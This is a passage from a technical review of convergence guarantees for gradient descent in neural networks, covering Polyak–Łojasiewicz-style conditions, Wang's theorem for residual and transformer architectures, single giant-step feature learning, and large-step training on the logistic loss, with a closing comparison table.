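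In an experiment with 100 examples and 2,000 neurons, networks with s = 1 trained fastest but their weights hardly moved, while smaller values of s gave slower training and more movement. In a second experiment, with labels from a single ReLU neuron, every version reached almost zero training error, but the asymmetric networks predicted new labels much better. The theorem did not cover the first experiment. With the measured smallest eigenvalue of about 0.0001, it would require more than 10¹⁶ neurons and a learning rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, whereas Caron and colleagues used 2,000 neurons and a rate of 1.

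This construction includes moving neurons, but the convergence proof does not use them. The guaranteed rate comes entirely from the fixed part of the kernel and disappears at s = 0.

### A lower bound on the gradient

A different approach drops the fixed kernel and asks only that the gradient stay large while the loss is large. A loss L satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition of the kind used here, with constant μ, if

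‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL

at every point of some region of weights. Under gradient flow dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so as long as the weights stay in the region, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2μt). The original condition measures the loss from its minimum over all weights. As *Fit without fear* (2021) points out, that makes it impossible to check at a single point.

In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) use the version above, which they call PL*. For the summed square loss, ‖∇L‖² = eᵀHe, where e is the vector of errors and H is the tangent kernel, so the condition holds wherever the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least μ.

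The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 from the catapult example, with two weights and one training example, shows how much this allows. Points arbitrarily close to its curve of minima have negative curvature in some direction, so the loss is not convex even near a minimum. But

‖∇L‖² = 2(w₁² + w₂²)L,

so the condition holds everywhere except at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the kernel is zero. Liu and colleagues argue that this is typical. With P weights and n examples, one expects the set of points with a singular kernel to have P − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space, which here leaves a single point.

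The condition only has to hold within the distance the weights travel. Under gradient flow, the error ‖e‖ shrinks by at least √μ per unit of distance, so the total path is at most ‖e(0)‖/√μ. For example, if training starts at w₁ = w₂ = √2, the output is 2 and the error is 1. Within a distance of 1 from that point, the kernel w₁² + w₂² is at least 1, so μ = 1 and the path is no longer than 1. Gradient flow therefore converges. A proof based on a fixed kernel would not cover this case, because the kernel falls from 4 to 2 during training.

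For gradient descent, Liu and colleagues use a larger radius, R = 2B‖e(0)‖/μ, where B bounds the norm of the gradient matrix J. If the condition holds within this radius, the region contains a zero-loss solution and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. In a wide network with a linear output layer, the permitted learning rate is close to 1/λ_max, about half the stability limit of the linearised model.

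To show that wide networks meet the condition, though, Liu and colleagues again rely on small movement. The second derivatives shrink as 1/√m, which keeps the kernel nearly constant within R. For one hidden layer, the required width is of order nR⁸/λ_min². In the worst case both B and ‖e(0)‖ are of order √n, so the width is of order n⁹/λ_min¹⁰, more than Du and colleagues need. The advantage of their approach is that it also covers networks with a non-linear output layer, whose kernels change at any width. If the slope of the output function stays above ρ, the smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times its value without that function, so convergence still follows.

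Recent versions are local. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, the constant is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation minus the most it can fall within a region around the initial weights. The width needed for this region to exist grows as the cube of the depth, with no power of n. But the exponential convergence result assumes that training with a fixed step size stays inside the region, and an earlier proof that it does so applies only to a decreasing step size.

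The paper reports measurements from a network of width 512 trained to separate handwritten threes from eights. The smallest eigenvalue, computed on 100 images, fell from 0.079 to 0.062 in about the first 15 epochs and then stayed level. In the middle of training, the squared gradient was at least 6.87 times twice the loss, about a hundred times the guaranteed value. Part of this margin comes from measuring the loss relative to its final value of 0.049 instead of zero. The width-1,024 network that left the lazy regime at this learning rate shows that the containment assumption can fail in ordinary runs.

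The paper cites related work from 2025 that makes similar trade-offs. Xu and co-workers derived local conditions for two-layer linear networks under weaker assumptions on step size, width and initialisation. An and Lu assumed a local condition and proved that SGD converges with positive probability.

### Transformers from almost any starting point

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) has a theorem for far more realistic networks. It applies to stacks of residual blocks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, including transformers that normalise the input of each block. The activation functions must be analytic (equal to a power series near every point), which allows GELU and tanh but excludes ReLU. Training is full-batch gradient descent on an averaged square loss.

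The proof uses a property of analytic functions: one that is non-zero somewhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. The kernel's determinant is such a function of the weights and the data. If one layer has enough weights to make the determinant non-zero somewhere, the kernel is invertible for almost all weights. Wang then shows that, except at finitely many learning rates, gradient descent from almost every start never lands exactly on the exceptional set. A small rescaling of the blocks may also be necessary. At every step s the loss therefore satisfies

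‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μ_s/n)L, with μ_s > 0.

The kernel can change freely, because μ_s is its smallest eigenvalue at the current weights and not at the start.

Only one fully connected block near the output needs to be wide, but its width must exceed nd, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of both inputs and outputs. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 coordinates each, that is about 154 million neurons. The bound looks loose because the proof of the rank condition uses only n of those neurons, which suggests that 50,000 would be enough.

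The learning rate must be below (2 − δ)/S, where δ is a chosen safety margin between 0 and 2 and S bounds the sharpness where training takes place. Under standard initialisation and some further assumptions on the architecture, the permitted rate is at least of order

1/(1 + √(r × depth))^q.

Here r is the largest bottleneck dimension, where the bottleneck of a weight matrix is the smaller of its two dimensions. A layer that expands 768 coordinates to a million neurons and contracts them back has r = 768, so adding neurons does not lower the rate. But in an ordinary fully connected network with m × m matrices, r equals m, so the rate does fall with width. The exponent q is unspecified, and for r = 768 and 12 layers the expression is about 10⁻⁴ if q is 2 and about 10⁻¹² if q is 6. The result therefore describes how the rate scales but does not give a usable value. Since the step stays below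 the limit for steady descent, the theorem does not cover the edge of stability.

### Does a small gradient mean a small loss?

Wang proves that gradient descent reaches a region where ‖∇L‖ is at most a threshold ε. This follows from steady descent alone. Each step with a larger gradient lowers the loss by at least ηδε²/2, and the loss cannot go below zero, so there are at most 2L(0)/(ηδε²) such steps. The invertible kernel gives further information about the loss, but the size of μ_s limits how much.

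A separate theorem shows that, outside the exceptional set, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. This is because the gradient is Jᵀe/n, and if the kernel JJᵀ is invertible, Jᵀe is zero only when every error is zero.

The result does not quite close the gap, because gradient descent may approach a point in the exceptional set without ever reaching it. In the two-weight loss, for example, weights that start at w₁ = −w₂ shrink towards zero when the step is small, and at zero the loss is ½ and the kernel vanishes. The kernel is positive at every step, as the theorem guarantees, but the loss never falls below ½. Only a line of starting points leads to this limit in the example, but Wang does not prove that bad limits are equally rare in large networks.

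The inequality also bounds the loss when the gradient is small. If ‖∇L‖ = ε, the loss is at most nε²/(2μ_s). With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.05 if μ_s is 1, but 500 if μ_s is 0.0001. A positive lower bound on μ_s along the whole path would give convergence to zero loss. Lazy proofs obtain such a lower bound by keeping the kernel nearly constant.

Lowering ε can also reduce the permitted learning rate. The proof shows that training stays within a ball around some stationary point, using a constant that can be as large as the ball's radius divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this ball may grow as 1/ε, and the permitted learning rate falls as it grows. Wang's estimate of the learning rate therefore keeps ε above a multiple of 1/√(r × depth).

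### One giant step

Another group of proofs uses a step that is large by design. With an initial output of zero and the factor 1/√m, the first step moves neuron r by

(ηa_r/√m) Σᵢ yᵢσ′(w_r · xᵢ)xᵢ.

If η is of order √m, the movement does not shrink with width. Caron and colleagues note that features then change even at s = 1, but that the network becomes unstable, as Yang and Hu's classification implies.

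Analyses of a single giant step avoid the instability by updating only the first layer, then fitting the output weights with the new features fixed. The fit is a convex problem, so its convergence is guaranteed. Ba and co-workers studied this procedure in 2022, with the width, the number of examples and the input dimension growing together. After a small first step, the new features outperformed the random ones but could not outperform the best linear function of the input. After a step that changed the weights by as much as their initial size, they could outperform that linear function for some targets.

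The step helps because σ′ has a non-zero average for an activation like the ReLU, so every neuron is pushed along nearly the same line, given by the sum of the yᵢxᵢ. If the labels depend on one hidden direction and have a linear component, this sum points roughly along that direction. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi showed in the same year that when the linear part is absent or removed, a step of this kind can find the hidden directions from the quadratic part of the target, using on the order of d² examples.

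These results prove that large steps can learn features and outperform fixed kernels on such targets. But they cover only one step followed by a linear fit, whereas ordinary training keeps changing all the layers at once.

### Large steps with the logistic loss

Some convergence proofs for classification allow a large constant step throughout training. One example is a linear model trained on the average logistic loss, with inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of γ, meaning that some unit vector u satisfies yᵢ(u · xᵢ) ≥ γ for every example. The sharpness is at most ¼, so the loss falls at every step if η is below 8. With a larger η the loss may rise, but a classical argument about the perceptron, an early linear classifier, still applies.

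Let gᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label of example i, and G the average of the gᵢ. If the weights start at zero, each step

- increases w · u by at least ηγG,
- increases ‖w‖² by at most 0.56η + η²G.

The constant 0.56 arises because z/(1 + eᶻ) never exceeds 0.279. As w · u cannot exceed ‖w‖, adding up T steps gives

ΣG ≤ 1/γ² + 0.75√(T/η)/γ.

The average of G therefore goes to zero at any learning rate. When G falls below 1/(2n), every gᵢ is below ½, so the model classifies all the examples correctly. With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and η = 10,000 (1,250 times the limit for steady descent), this happens within about 280,000 steps.

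Wu, Bartlett and co-workers proved a sharper version in 2024. The loss oscillates for a number of steps proportional to η, then falls as 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. If training runs for T steps, choosing η proportional to T gives a final loss of order 1/T². Large steps therefore speed up training, even though the loss sometimes rises early on.

The perceptron argument extends to a two-layer network if the activation is a leaky ReLU, with slope 1 for positive inputs and b > 0 for negative ones. Suppose only the hidden weights are trained, starting near zero, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. Both bounds then hold with γ replaced by bγ, and neither depends on the width. If η is of order √m or more, individual neurons can also move by amounts that do not shrink as the width grows.

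Cai, Wu and co-workers studied a broader class of two-layer networks in 2024, also at any width. They showed that once the loss falls below a threshold set by the step size, it decreases steadily and a normalised margin nearly always grows. If the data are linearly separable and the activation's slope stays above a positive constant, the oscillating phase ends after finitely many steps.

The proof allows large steps, moving neurons and practical widths at once. However, its guarantee that the oscillations end applies only to data that a linear classifier could already fit, so it does not cover tasks where the network has to learn non-linear features to fit its training set.

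The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Approach | Width | Step size | Do features move? | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, for comparison | n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³) | λ_min/n² | Hardly | Zero loss, exponentially fast |
| Chizat and Bach | Infinite | Infinitely small | Yes | A global minimum, if the flow converges |
| Mei and colleagues, with noise | Much larger than D | Much smaller than 1/D | Yes | The minimum of a penalised loss |
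| Caron and colleagues | n⁴/(λ_min⁴s²δ) | sλ_min/n² | Yes, if s < 1 | Zero loss, exponentially fast |
| Liu and colleagues, one hidden layer | nR⁸/λ_min² | About 1/λ_max | Hardly, except through a non-linear output | Zero loss, exponentially fast |
| *From Sublinear to Linear* | Depth cubed | At most 1/sharpness | Within a small region | The lowest loss in the region, if training stays there |
| Wang | One block wider than nd | 1/(1 + √(r × depth))^q | Yes | A small gradient, not necessarily a small loss |
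| Ba and co-workers | Proportional to n and d | One giant step | Yes, once | The best output layer for the new features |
| Cai and co-workers | Any | Any constant | Yes | Steady descent after finitely many steps, if the data are linearly separable |
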